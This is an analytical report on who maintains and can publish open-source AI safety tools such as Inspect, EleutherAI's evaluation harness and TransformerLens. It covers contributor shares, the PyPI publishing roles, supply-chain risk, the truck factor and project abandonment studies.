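# Maintainer trust and sanctions compliance in open-source AI safety tools

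## The tools, the people with access, and the path from a code change to a user

AI safety tools are programs that test AI models, filter their inputs and outputs, or show how they work internally. Companies, governments and independent researchers use them to judge whether a model is safe to release or run. Many of these tools are open-source, which means anyone may read, copy and change the code, and propose their changes to the original project. Far fewer people can accept those changes or release a new version, and everyone who installs the tool depends on them. Sanctions, a government's legal restrictions on dealings with particular people, organisations or countries, can also limit whom a project works with.

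### Four kinds of safety tool

An evaluation harness runs a model on a set of tasks and scores its answers. The introductory example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* has the usual parts: a dataset, solvers and a scorer. The dataset pairs questions with correct answers. In one question, a sweater is in a bucket, Noah leaves the patio, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model is asked where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the correct answer is "pantry". The solvers put the question to the model, in this case instructing it to reason step by step and then critique its answer. Because models tend to answer in sentences, the scorer in this example is a second language model, which compares each answer with the one in the dataset. The harness then combines the scores into the figure that people quote.

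Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, from the nonprofit research institute EleutherAI, covers over 60 academic benchmarks and is the backend for a public leaderboard at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It has been used in hundreds of papers and by dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, so a scoring error in it could affect many results.

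A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images as harmful or acceptable. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The forum writes its policy in plain words, gives the classifier the policy and a post, and gets back a verdict with its reasoning. Traditional classifiers are not given a written policy. Their developers train them to infer the rule from thousands of labelled examples. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) pairs the unsafe prompt "How to make a bomb" with the safe prompt "How to make a cake", so that the model does not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. The team also found that changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples moved borderline cases from one label to the other. Where a classifier draws the line therefore depends on training data that its users may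 never see, and the finished product is a file of numerical weights, which nobody can read as they could ordinary code.

Providers run classifiers live to filter what passes between a user and a model. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) points out that researchers also use them to score attacks on a model or measure how often it refuses. A fault in one classifier can therefore weaken a filter and distort a test.

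A guardrail framework is the software that runs such checks around a deployed model. NVIDIA describes its own, NeMo Guardrails, as a library that intercepts inputs and outputs and blocks or modifies them. For example, when a customer writes to a chatbot on a shop's website, the message first goes through a check for jailbreaks, the prompts people write to get around a model's rules. If the message passes, the model writes a reply, and another check masks any phone number in it before the customer sees it. The checks often come from outside the framework. NVIDIA's *Overview of the NeMo Guardrails Library* lists, among many others, Meta's classifier Llama Guard, Microsoft's personal-data detector Presidio, and components from another framework, Guardrails AI. That framework has a public hub of ready-made checks that developers can combine, which Guardrails AI's *What is Guardrails?* calls validators.

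An interpretability library gives researchers access to a model's activations, the numbers the model computes between a prompt and an answer. TransformerLens places named hooks throughout a model, where a researcher's own code can read, change or replace these numbers. In TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a two-line function sets the output of one attention head, a component that carries information from one part of a text to another, to zero while the model processes "Hello, world". If the model's predictions shift, the head was contributing to them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes such experiments as the last step of the field's usual cycle, in which researchers break a model into parts, hypothesize what a part does, and then intervene to test the hypothesis. If the library returns the wrong numbers, this test fails to catch mistakes made in the earlier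 steps.

### From a proposal to an install command

Suppose someone notices that a harness marks "the pantry" as wrong because the stored answer is "pantry", and writes a fix. The harness's code is in a repository, a shared folder with a full history of changes, on a site such as GitHub. The person with the fix is a contributor, a term for anyone who proposes a change, whether or not they have the power to accept it. Contributors to a public project rarely need permission to start. As GitHub's *Pull requests* explains, they can copy the repository, edit the copy and open a pull request, a proposal to merge the edits into the original.

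At this point, nobody has had to trust the contributor much. Automated tests may run on the proposal, but GitHub normally prevents outside proposals from accessing the credentials used to publish the project. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes one exception, a type of automated trigger that it calls "fundamentally dangerous by design".

Reviewers then see the change line by line, along with the discussion around it and the test results. GitHub's *About pull requests* presents review as the stage for catching problems before they reach the main code. Users are trusting the reviewer's attention and also the project's settings, because GitHub does not require review by default. A project can require a certain number of approvals from people with write permission, but according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, this requirement does not apply to administrators unless someone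 turns that on too. A project can also set GitHub to cancel an approval if a contributor adds new code after it was given.

A maintainer, someone who can accept changes into a project or publish its releases, then merges the fix into the main code. Contributors can become maintainers by doing useful work for long enough, which is how the attacker behind the xz backdoor became one. Merging does not deliver the fix to most users, because they do not install from the repository.

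A code change then goes through the build pipeline, the automated jobs that test, package and publish the code. The instructions for these jobs are usually kept in the same repository. The jobs run on machines operated by a company such as GitHub and use components written by other people. The package index Ecosyste.ms listed a build job for Inspect that used components from GitHub, the company Chartboost and an individual developer's account. A component that runs during packaging could alter the package after every reviewer had approved the source. *Supply chain threats*, part of the SLSA framework for securing software against tampering, distinguishes source integrity (whether the accepted code is what the project intended and has stayed unchanged since) from build integrity (whether the package was built from that code). Reviewing a pull request helps protect source integrity but does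 little for build integrity.

The finished package goes to a registry, which for the Python harnesses, frameworks and libraries above is PyPI, the Python Package Index. Uploading a new version requires a publishing right, which is separate from the power to merge because GitHub and PyPI keep their own lists of people for each project. PyPI's *Common questions* describes two roles. An "owner" can upload versions, delete them and add other people. A "maintainer", in PyPI's narrower use of the word, can upload but cannot add anyone or delete anything. Someone who merges code every day may therefore have no role on PyPI, and the right to publish may still belong to a person who stopped writing code years ago.

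Some projects deliberately separate permission to merge code from permission to publish releases. Jazzband, a collective of Python developers, favoured giving all members full access to its projects but restricted releases, because a bad actor could otherwise have published malicious code under the collective's name.

To upload anything, a person or build pipeline has to prove its identity, usually with an access token, a secret string that lets its holder act as that person or program. PyPI's ordinary tokens work until someone revokes them, so a thief who copies one can use it until the rightful holder notices. A single token can cover every project on an account. PyPI now recommends an alternative called Trusted Publishing, in which a project registers a particular build pipeline with PyPI in advance. When the pipeline runs, GitHub issues a short-lived proof of which repository and job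 the request comes from. If the proof matches the registration, PyPI returns a token that works for 15 minutes.

This leaves much less to steal, but it again ties the right to publish to the right to merge. By default, anyone with unrestricted commit access to the repository can rewrite the publishing instructions, and so can in practice publish releases without appearing on PyPI's list. PyPI suggests having designated people approve each release before the pipeline can get its token. The registration also belongs to the project, not to the person who set it up, so it stays in force after the project removes that person's account.

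Someone with an ordinary upload token can also publish a package containing code that never appeared in the repository, so no reviewer would have had a chance to see it. A provenance attestation, which is a signed statement of which source code and build pipeline produced a package, makes this mismatch visible to anyone who checks. PyPI (2024) announced support for attestations in November 2024, when projects had already published more than 20,000 of them. An attestation is evidence of where a package came from, but it doesn't show that the code is harmless, because a malicious maintainer who uses the normal pipeline can get one too.

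At the end of the path, a user types `pip install inspect-ai`. Pip normally fetches the newest stable version, and the code then runs with the user's permissions. PyPI provides a hash for each file so that the user can check that the download matches the upload, but this does not help if the wrong person uploaded the file. Safety classifiers often reach users differently. Users download gpt-oss-safeguard's weights from Hugging Face, for example, so they rely on whoever can upload to OpenAI's account there.

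The install command also brings in dependencies, the other packages a tool needs to work. Each dependency has its own contributors, maintainers, build pipeline and publishing rights, and usually its own dependencies, so the path from proposal to upload repeats for each one. In December 2025 the *Language Model Evaluation Harness* stopped including two large packages, PyTorch and Hugging Face's transformers, in its basic install. Users still have to add them to test a Hugging Face model on their own machines.

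### Harm to the machine and false results

Tampering anywhere along this path can put malicious code on the machine that runs a safety tool. That code could delete files or install other programs, but credentials are an obvious target because safety tools need them to do their job. Users following Inspect's instructions put a model provider's access token in an environment variable, a setting that programs started from the same session can read. TransformerLens needs a Hugging Face token in the same place to load restricted models such as Llama. Malicious code in either tool or its dependencies could send the token to an attacker, who could then run models at the victim's expense or, depending on what the token covers, access private models and data. Malicious code in any other Python package could do the same.

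The other integrity failure is a false result about a model, which can occur without the machine being compromised. A harness could count harmful answers as refusals. A classifier could pass one type of content it should flag, or an interpretability library could return activations that the model never produced.

An ordinary update can also cause such a failure. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that version 4.54 of the transformers library changed how the layers of Qwen and Llama models return their activations, from a tuple (a short list of items) to a single array of numbers. Code that asked for the first item of the tuple could then get a slice of the array instead, without an error message. The change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, though Dumas gives no count. Dumas's own library caught the problem on the first day because it tests every model on loading, for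 instance by checking that arrays have the expected shape and that an intervention changes the output. Dumas regards these as sanity checks and acknowledges that they may miss subtler bugs. The episode is good evidence that a dependency can corrupt findings unnoticed, though it doesn't show that anyone has done this deliberately.

Deliberate falsification might be hard to tell from normal variation, because tools often give different results even when nobody has tampered with them. The *Language Model Evaluation Harness* can run models through vLLM, a faster program than Hugging Face's, and its developers warn that the outputs occasionally differ. TransformerLens returns different activations in its current default mode than in its older one, for legitimate technical reasons. Settings can matter more than either of these differences. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the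 user can treat as unsafe or as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for both choices (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 100 is perfect). On the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest version scored 68.9 when "controversial" meant unsafe and 82.8 when it meant safe. On the Aegis benchmark, treating it as unsafe gave the higher score, 91.4 against 76.0. Someone who wanted to shift a safety result might only need to change a default, which a reviewer could easily take for a matter of taste.

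## Who maintains the main evaluation, classifier and interpretability tools

A government, several companies, two nonprofits, a university and independent research groups control the 14 safety tools in the table below. Garak and PyRIT test a model by sending it large numbers of hostile prompts and scoring the replies. ShieldGemma is a safety classifier. SAELens trains sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Researchers use nnsight to read and change activations, including those of large models running on someone else's machines.

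Download counts and GitHub stars are only a rough guide to how many people use a tool. Automated jobs reinstall packages constantly, so downloads far outnumber users, and starring a project is little more than bookmarking it. The download figure for Inspect comes from DepScope's *inspect-ai* (2026), an automatically generated page. The dates of the figures differ by row, and a dash marks a missing figure.

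| Tool | Controlling organisation | Country | Named maintainers | Funding | Usage | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | UK | JJ Allaire | Government | 3.3 million downloads a week | July to September 2026 |
| Inspect Evals | Generality Labs (nonprofit) | UK | Jay Bailey, Celia Waggoner and four others (2025) | Government contract and grants (2025) | UK and US government institutes, METR | November 2026 |
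| Language Model Evaluation Harness | EleutherAI (nonprofit) | US | Baber Abbasi, Stella Biderman | Grants and donations | 9,961 GitHub stars | September 2025 |
| garak | NVIDIA | US | Leon Derczynski | Company | – | 2025 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | US | Microsoft's AI Red Team | Company | – | 2025 |
| NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA | US | – | Company | – | 2025 |
| Guardrails AI | Company of the same name | US | – | Venture capital | – | 2025 |
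| Llama Guard | Meta | US | – | Company | – | 2025 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | US | – | Company | – | 2025 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | US | – | Company | – | 2025 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | China | Qwen Team | Company | – | 2025 |
| TransformerLens | Independent project | – | Bryce Meyer | – | 2,593 GitHub stars | April 2026 |
| SAELens | Independent project | – | Joseph Bloom, David Chanin and others | – | – | 2025 |
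| nnsight | Northeastern University | US | David Bau's research group | US National Science Foundation | – | 2025 |

### Two people and most of Inspect's pull requests

By 5 September 2025, Inspect had received 1,613 pull requests on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms. Two people appear to have opened 1,000 of them, or 62%. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, appears to have opened 655 from two accounts, jjallaire (475) and jjallaire-aisi (180). A second person, with the username dragonstyle, had opened 345. The next most active account had opened 75.

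The same three accounts opened 63% of Inspect's pull requests (883 of 1,403) in the year before the snapshot, up from 56% (117 of 210) before that. Inspect attracted many more outside contributors as it grew, but its two main developers increased their output even faster.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors, which gives a very different impression. Both numbers can be right, because a count of contributors gives someone who made one small correction the same weight as Allaire. In the September 2025 snapshot, 155 accounts had opened at least one pull request, including a bot that updates dependencies. Of these, 84 had opened exactly one, which together made up only 5% of all pull requests.

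The 62% figure is also a flawed measure of control. It counts all 1,613 pull requests, but maintainers had merged only 1,218 of them. The two main developers' share of the merged ones could be anywhere from about 50%, if they wrote every unmerged pull request, to 82%, if they wrote none of them. The figure also counts a one-word change the same as a rewrite of half the program. Above all, it doesn't count approvals, so someone who only approves other people's work has a lot of power but wouldn't appear in it.

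Ecosyste.ms also labels ten accounts as Inspect maintainers. These seem to belong to eight people and the institute. The label apparently comes from GitHub, which marks people as "collaborators" when a project has invited them to its repository. Two of the ten had opened only a handful of pull requests or issues between them. If their invitations included permission to merge, they had the same formal power over the code as Allaire, subject to the project's settings.

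It is also hard to tell who employs these people. Accounts with a government abbreviation in the username, such as "aisi" or "dsit", opened 350 pull requests, or 22%. The true share of government work is almost certainly higher, because Allaire opened most of his pull requests under a personal username. In November 2024 he was a staff engineer at the institute and led Inspect's development, according to Allaire's *Case Study* (2024). An employee of Anthropic, whose models Inspect tests, has probably also helped to write it, because an account named evanmiller-anthropic opened nine pull requests.

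Allaire's position has since changed, which makes it less clear who runs Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute now describes him as the founder of Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluation software. When Anthropic gave its alignment-testing tool Petri to Meridian in 2026, it listed Inspect among Meridian's tools, and IT Brief New Zealand reported that Meridian already hosted Inspect. But the code is still in a British government account on GitHub, and the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) names the institute as the author. In its list of Inspect extensions, the institute credits Meridian with some, such as Scout, which analyses transcripts, and itself with others, such as a package for running tests on isolated virtual machines.

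Most likely, the government owns the repository and Meridian does much of the development. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how the two divide decisions. That division affects whom to hold responsible for a change, since a government institute and an independent nonprofit answer to different people.

Inspect is very active, with ten releases in September 2026, the last on the 26th. The November 2026 release of Inspect Evals requires Inspect version 0.3.285 or later, so Inspect's developers had published at least one more version by then. Ecosyste.ms counted 1.9 million downloads in a month in September 2025, and DepScope counted 3.3 million in a week in July 2026, about seven times the earlier rate. Neither page has a newer breakdown of who wrote the changes, so the 62% figure may no longer hold.

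### EleutherAI's harness and TransformerLens

More people share the work on EleutherAI's harness. Ecosyste.ms counted 2,953 commits (saved changes to the repository) up to 1 May 2025. Lintang Sutawika made 687, Hailey Schoelkopf made 456 under two email addresses, EleutherAI co-founder Leo Gao made 341, and Baber Abbasi made 271. These four made 59% of the commits.

| Project and period | Changes counted | Two most active people | Their share |
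|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, to 5 September 2025 | 1,613 pull requests | 1,000 | 62% |
| Inspect, previous 12 months | 1,403 pull requests | 883 | 63% |
| Harness, to 1 May 2025 | 2,953 commits | 1,143 | 39% |
| Harness, previous 12 months | 390 commits | 131 | 34% |

The all-time commit totals are a poor guide to who was running the harness in 2025. In the last 12 months of the snapshot, Abbasi made 92 of the 390 commits and Schoelkopf made 39. Sutawika, who is first on the all-time list, made eight, and Gao does not appear at all.

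Commits and pull requests also measure different things. Over its history, the harness has averaged about two and a half commits per merged pull request. In the most recent year it had 390 commits and 418 merged pull requests, although the two 12-month periods ended four months apart. The project probably started combining each pull request into a single commit. If so, the all-time commit counts overstate earlier contributors' share of the work.

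Even so, the harness seems to depend less on its core developers. By 1 September 2025 it had received 1,864 pull requests from 484 accounts, about three times as many accounts as Inspect. Its pull requests took an average of 18 days to close and received 1.9 comments each, compared with one day and 0.3 comments for Inspect. Inspect's averages would fit a small team that mostly handles its own proposals and discusses them elsewhere. They could also mean lighter review, but they do not show who read the code or how carefully.

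Public labels are unreliable here too. Ecosyste.ms listed Stella Biderman and Schoelkopf as the harness's active maintainers but left out Abbasi, who had made more than twice as many commits as anyone else that year, possibly because GitHub lets people keep their membership of an organisation private. EleutherAI co-founded the EvalEval Coalition, a research group whose *Evaluation Harness and Tutorials* names Abbasi and Biderman as chairs of the group's project on the harness. In August 2025, the harness scored 5.8 out of 10 on OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated security check.

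Less information is available about TransformerLens. An April 2026 listing on the software index SourcePulse names Neel Nanda as its creator and Bryce Meyer as its maintainer. The project was active, with 36 pull requests in the previous 30 days and a code change the day before. The listing doesn't break the work down by author, so Meyer's share can't be calculated from it. If Meyer reviewed every pull request alone, that would have meant more than one a day on average.

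### Who can publish a release

None of these counts shows who can release a new version of a tool. In September 2025 PyPI listed two accounts for Inspect, which Ecosyste.ms calls maintainers. They were jjallaire, which had the role of owner, and aisi-inspect, which appears to belong to the institute as a whole. PyPI does not publish who can log in to a shared account, so anywhere from one person to an entire team could have been able to release Inspect.

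The software-security company Socket still found two maintainers in January 2026, but DepScope found one in July. Either one account had lost its maintainer role by then or the two services count differently.

In May 2026 PyPI listed Allaire's account on 15 projects, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, the separately managed Inspect Evals, Meridian's Scout and several packages connected with Petri. The account could therefore release new versions of all 15, and a problem with that login could affect every one of them, even though the tools look independent on an organisation chart.

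The account list may not include everyone who could publish Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute released version 0.3.204 in April 2026 without using PyPI's Trusted Publishing system, and in July DepScope also recorded an ordinary token as the publishing method. Inspect's repository includes an automated publishing job, so the token may have been stored there, accessible to anyone who could change that job.

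A link to the harness's repository doesn't show that EleutherAI released a PyPI package, because whoever uploads the package can fill in that link. Besides the official package, lm-eval, PyPI had one called lmeval-trunk that also listed EleutherAI's repository as its source. A single account owned lmeval-trunk, which had 18 downloads in the month before the snapshot and may be harmless.

Outsiders can see even less about who maintains the safety classifiers. Hugging Face shows which organisation a model belongs to, and the model's history can show which account uploaded a file, but the site doesn't list everyone at Meta, Google, OpenAI or Alibaba who could have uploaded it. Similarly, GitHub doesn't show the public who can write to a code repository. For most of the tools in the table, then, nobody outside the project can identify everyone whose account could change what users download.

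### What ownership means for continuity and accountability

Inspect belongs to an identifiable public body that answers to Parliament, and government ownership seems to reassure users. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own evaluation software with Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo wrote in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it had worried about losing control over major design decisions. It switched partly because it trusted the team to maintain the software "for at least a few years". That judgement is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee maintenance, and Inspect's creator has since founded another organisation.

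Maintenance of Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect, has been much less secure. A different team manages the collection, and even Jay, its head of technology and standards, called the structure "pretty confusing". In 2025 the British nonprofit Arcadia Impact was managing it under contract to the UK AI Security Institute. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) describes the present maintainer as a London nonprofit, which now accepts pull requests only from people it has approved in advance. The package's author field still names the institute, so a user who checked only that field would contact the wrong organisation.

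The project's finances in late 2025 are unusually well documented because the team asked for money in public. *Inspect Evals*, a proposal on the charitable funding platform Manifund, put the institute's contract for September to November at £53,000. The team had asked to expand from 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but the contract left it with 1.2, partly because the money now had to cover VAT. The team estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most users promptly, but expected to have fewer than 45.

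It therefore asked for $50,000 and warned that without it most code reviews and bug fixes might stop. The team was appealing to donors, so it had a reason to stress the danger. Still, its users included the UK and US government institutes that test models before release, and the shortfall was small for organizations like these. Neel Nanda, the creator of TransformerLens, gave the last $20,000. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, offered $10,000 and argued that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions.

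The paid engineers were also spread across Britain and Australia. Several worked part-time, and one was about to divide his time between Inspect Evals and contract work for Anthropic. Volunteers wrote many of the tests. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), the project periodically organised groups of them to add new benchmarks. A government contract paid for some of the maintenance, but much of the work came from people with no obligation to the government.

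Individual grants pay for some of the remaining work. Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect* describes a developer who ended up working on the project for seven months and had 28 pull requests merged into Inspect and 25 into Inspect Evals. Meridian based one of its packages on some of this work. This is a good return on a small grant, but a grantee has no duty to keep fixing the code once the money runs out.

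EleutherAI is larger, with 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It has existed since 2020 and has been a registered nonprofit since 2023, so the harness should be able to survive the loss of any one developer. Accountability is harder to judge because EleutherAI works mainly through a public chat server and says it does not strongly distinguish employees there from volunteers or outside collaborators. That openness helps newcomers take part, but a company that relies on the harness may find it hard to tell whether the person answering its question speaks for EleutherAI.

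Companies can usually pay for maintenance more easily than any of these groups. If a developer leaves NVIDIA or Microsoft, the company can assign another one to garak or PyRIT. It can also drop a tool when its business priorities change, without consulting the tool's users. Anyone who has downloaded the published weights of a classifier such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard can keep using that version or adapt it. But outsiders can rarely reproduce the training because they lack the data, so they can't continue development as Meta or Alibaba would.

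Company ownership also creates a conflict of interest when the tool evaluates the company's own models. Anthropic acknowledged this when it handed over Petri, which it had used in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It wanted Petri to be independent of any AI lab so that people across the industry would see the results as neutral. Moving the tool to a nonprofit helps with this, but it doesn't settle who will fund the nonprofit's work or whether the funders will include companies whose models it tests.

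The interpretability libraries have the weakest institutional backing. A professor at Northeastern and a public research grant support nnsight, but grants end, and the students who write much of a university's software graduate. TransformerLens and SAELens depend on named individuals, who may be as careful as anyone at a large company. But if one of them stops replying, users have no employer to complain to, and nobody is obliged to take over.

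The organisations in the table are connected through their staff and contributors. Sid Black, a co-founder of EleutherAI, was working at the UK AI Security Institute by 2025, and the usernames suggest that he contributed to both the harness and Inspect. Jay Bailey worked at the institute before he became technical lead of Inspect Evals. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and it means that people reviewing each other's code often have the relevant expertise. It also means that two tools with different owners may not provide fully independent checks on a model.

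Open licences offer some protection if a maintainer disappears. Inspect, the harness and TransformerLens all use the MIT licence, so anyone may copy the code and continue the work. But the copy does not inherit the original's name on PyPI. The usual install command will keep installing whatever the original publishers upload, unless they agree to transfer their publishing rights.

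## What happens when maintainers leave or hand over

Almost every long-lived tool goes through maintainer churn, in which the people or organisations that maintain it leave and are replaced. People who leave take their knowledge of the code with them, and their accounts often keep permission to change it. Most of the damage from churn comes from either this lost knowledge or this remaining access.

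### How a departure does damage

In *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025), a study of how companies manage open-source risk, an AI engineer says their company relied on a deep-learning annotation tool until its developer graduated and nobody took over. Later, the company could install the tool only with a list of exact dependency versions that the engineer had saved on a personal computer.

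Proposed fixes also pile up, and whoever inherits the backlog has to judge changes to code they are only beginning to understand. Merging quickly can let in a mistake or an attack, but waiting leaves users without the fixes. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on 174 projects, which found that those with higher turnover tended to fix bugs more slowly.

Code that nobody touches can still break, because the packages it depends on keep changing. Arcadia Impact reported that some tests in Inspect Evals stopped working when Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of a library. It warned that other tests could change silently, as interpretability experiments did after the transformers update.

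Users often check whether they have the newest version of a dependency, but this doesn't reveal an abandoned package, which never gets a newer one. *MALTA* (Panter and Eisty, 2026) examined 11,047 packages from Debian, a version of Linux. After adding signs of maintenance to the assessment, such as recent code changes and replies to pull requests, it reclassified 62.2% of the packages that had looked low-risk as high-risk. On average, these packages had gone five and a half years without a code change. Some may be finished, so a high-risk score is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove abandonment.

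Forgotten accounts are harder to notice. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) found that 44.3% of maintainers on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, had only packages that had gone two years without an update. An attacker who takes over such an account may go unnoticed because its owner has stopped watching it. The study counted anyone with one recently updated package as active, so the figure leaves out people who have retired from a project that others still update. Their accounts are the main concern for a busy tool like Inspect.

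Finally, an exhausted maintainer may hand the project to whoever offers to help. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) describes how this happened in 2018 to event-stream, an npm package. The new maintainer added code that stole cryptocurrency. The maintainer of xz was under similar pressure before a backdoor was added to that project.

### The truck factor

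The truck factor, or bus factor, is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of the code with nobody who knows it. Researchers usually estimate it from a project's history. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, by Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), uses a program that first identifies who knows each file, based on who created it and how many of the changes each person made. The program then removes the person who knows the most files, counts the files that nobody remaining knows, and repeats until these are more than half of all files. The truck factor is the number of people removed.

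Take an invented evaluation harness with ten files and three developers:

| Files | Who knows them |
|---|---|
| Four for scoring | Ana |
| Two for connecting to models | Ana and Ben |
| One for logging | Ben |
| One for loading datasets | Ben and Chloe |
| Two for packaging | Chloe |

Ana knows six files, Ben four and Chloe three, so the program removes Ana first. Only the four scoring files lose their last expert, because Ben also knows the two files that connect the harness to models. That is less than half of the ten files, so the program removes Ben as well. Seven files then have no expert, and the truck factor is two. If Ben had never worked on the two connection files, losing Ana alone would have left six files without an expert, and the truck factor would have been one.

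This calculation leaves out access. Suppose Chloe uploads every release herself and is the only person with a role on PyPI. If she disappeared, Ana and Ben would still know most of the code, but they couldn't publish a fix under the tool's name.

*A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the smallest number of developers who together made at least half of a project's commits. Of 189.9 million projects, 90.15% seemed to depend on a single developer. After the researchers merged names and addresses that belonged to the same person, the share rose to 96.48%. Most of these are probably personal projects with few users, but the correction can also matter for a large tool.

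By this measure, the Ecosyste.ms commit counts give EleutherAI's harness an all-time truck factor of three, or four if Hailey Schoelkopf's two email addresses count as two people. But an all-time truck factor can include people who have already left, and two of the three, Lintang Sutawika and Leo Gao, had almost stopped contributing by the last year of the data. Commits from that year alone give a truck factor of at least four.

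AI-written code makes these estimates less reliable, since someone can now submit a change without understanding it. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, simulated the effect on 24 popular GitHub projects. They treated some of each developer's lines in 10% to 50% of the files as if ChatGPT had written them, and most scenarios measurably changed the estimates. They assumed, plausibly but without testing it, that developers learn less from code they paste in. Coding agents now write much more code than developers were copying from ChatGPT in 2024, so the distortion has probably grown.

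### How often projects lose their key people

Avelino and colleagues studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found that 57% depended on one key developer (a truck factor of one) and another 25% depended on two. In 315 projects (16%), all the key developers had left, meaning none had made a commit for at least a year. New key developers later revived 128 of the 315. One person was enough in 86% of these recoveries, and most of the new key developers stepped in within a year.

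Nourry and colleagues repeated the study on 36,464 projects and found much worse outcomes. Almost 90% had lost their whole core team at least once, and only 27% of those had recovered. Popularity probably explains much of the difference. Nourry and colleagues included projects with as few as 20 stars, whereas Avelino and colleagues started from the 500 most-starred in each of six programming languages and excluded any that described themselves as unmaintained. The harness and TransformerLens have thousands of stars, so the lower rate of loss that Avelino and colleagues found is likely the better guide to them.

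The two studies also differ on which projects recover. Surviving projects tended to be younger and have fewer developers in the smaller sample, but older with more developers in the larger one. Neither age nor number of developers seems a safe way to predict whether a particular tool would find a new maintainer.

Registry data shows a similar pattern. Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem*, followed 403,048 Java libraries. Of those that appeared between 2015 and 2021, about one in four had its last release within a year of its first. The researchers counted a library as abandoned after two years without a release, so their count will include some finished software. The paper also cites a study of widely used npm packages, which are closer to the main safety tools. Maintainers abandoned 15% of those packages within six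 years.

Slowing releases are only a weak warning of abandonment. The most common pattern among abandoned libraries was a fast start, then a slowdown, then a long gap before the final release. It appeared in 5.7% of them, but also in 2.8% of active libraries. None of these studies gives a separate rate for AI safety tools, so for those we have to rely on the histories of individual tools.

### Inspect Evals: from a shared repository to a register

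Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a set of examples for Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute developed it with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, and officially launched it that November. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been writing the same benchmarks separately, with little peer review. The new repository offered dozens of evaluations that anyone could run with a single command.

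Arcadia's contract with the institute began in January 2025, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy supported volunteer coordination. By that autumn, Arcadia valued its work at about £110,000, a rough figure because the first contract also covered related work. Arcadia had sometimes paid contractors from its own budget to keep up.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the work required to accept code from volunteers. One manager supervised groups of five to ten engineers for five weeks. Each volunteer wrote a plan before writing code, and pairs tested each other's work. The team then ran leading models on part of the benchmark and investigated any score that differed from the published one by more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common, because benchmark authors often hadn't published their exact model settings.

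These checks were expensive, so contributors who couldn't afford a full benchmark run used a random sample, capped at $100 or 10% to 20% of the data, which could miss rare errors. The team also had to repeat its manual tests whenever the code changed. Abbas and colleagues warned that a central repository could become a single point of failure and spread mistakes across the field.

The team was changing. Alexandra Abbas, who had launched Arcadia's engineering group with Justin Olive, did not appear among the project's staff in autumn 2025. Matt Fisher had joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and was the main senior engineer six months later. The collection grew from more than 70 evaluations in July 2025 to more than 90 in September, as the government contract shrank. That month, eight staff at the UK and US government institutes sent detailed feedback. Users reported that they didn't fully trust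 the evaluations and repeated the quality checks themselves.

Generality Labs, the current maintainer, credits Arcadia as an early contributor on the package page but doesn't explain there when or why it took over. Jay, the project's head of technology, had earlier mentioned a restructuring, so part of Arcadia's team may have joined Generality Labs.

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals, which then had more than 120 evaluations, stopped accepting code for new ones. *About the Register* gives two reasons why a single package no longer worked. The first was conflicting dependencies, since a single installation can't support two evaluations that need different versions of the same library. The second was quality control, because thorough checks on every submission slowed contributors down and took too much of the maintainers' time. Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of servers, had similar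 problems with its own shared repository and replaced it with an index of outside repositories.

Researchers now keep new evaluations in their own repositories and send Inspect Evals a short file that points to them. The about 120 older evaluations stay in the package. Inspect Evals gives users instructions for copying a new evaluation's repository, installing its dependencies and running it. Adding one evaluation can no longer break another, and the central team has much less code to maintain.

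The register also requires users to trust more people. Users of the old package relied on one team to have reviewed every evaluation, but someone who runs 20 evaluations from the register may be relying on 20 owners, each of whom could leave, lose an account or make a mistake that nobody else checks. Most of the register's quality checks inform users but don't keep evaluations out. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, the project no longer enforces its earlier code standards and instead offers them to researchers for self-review. The team is considering minimum standards for entry.

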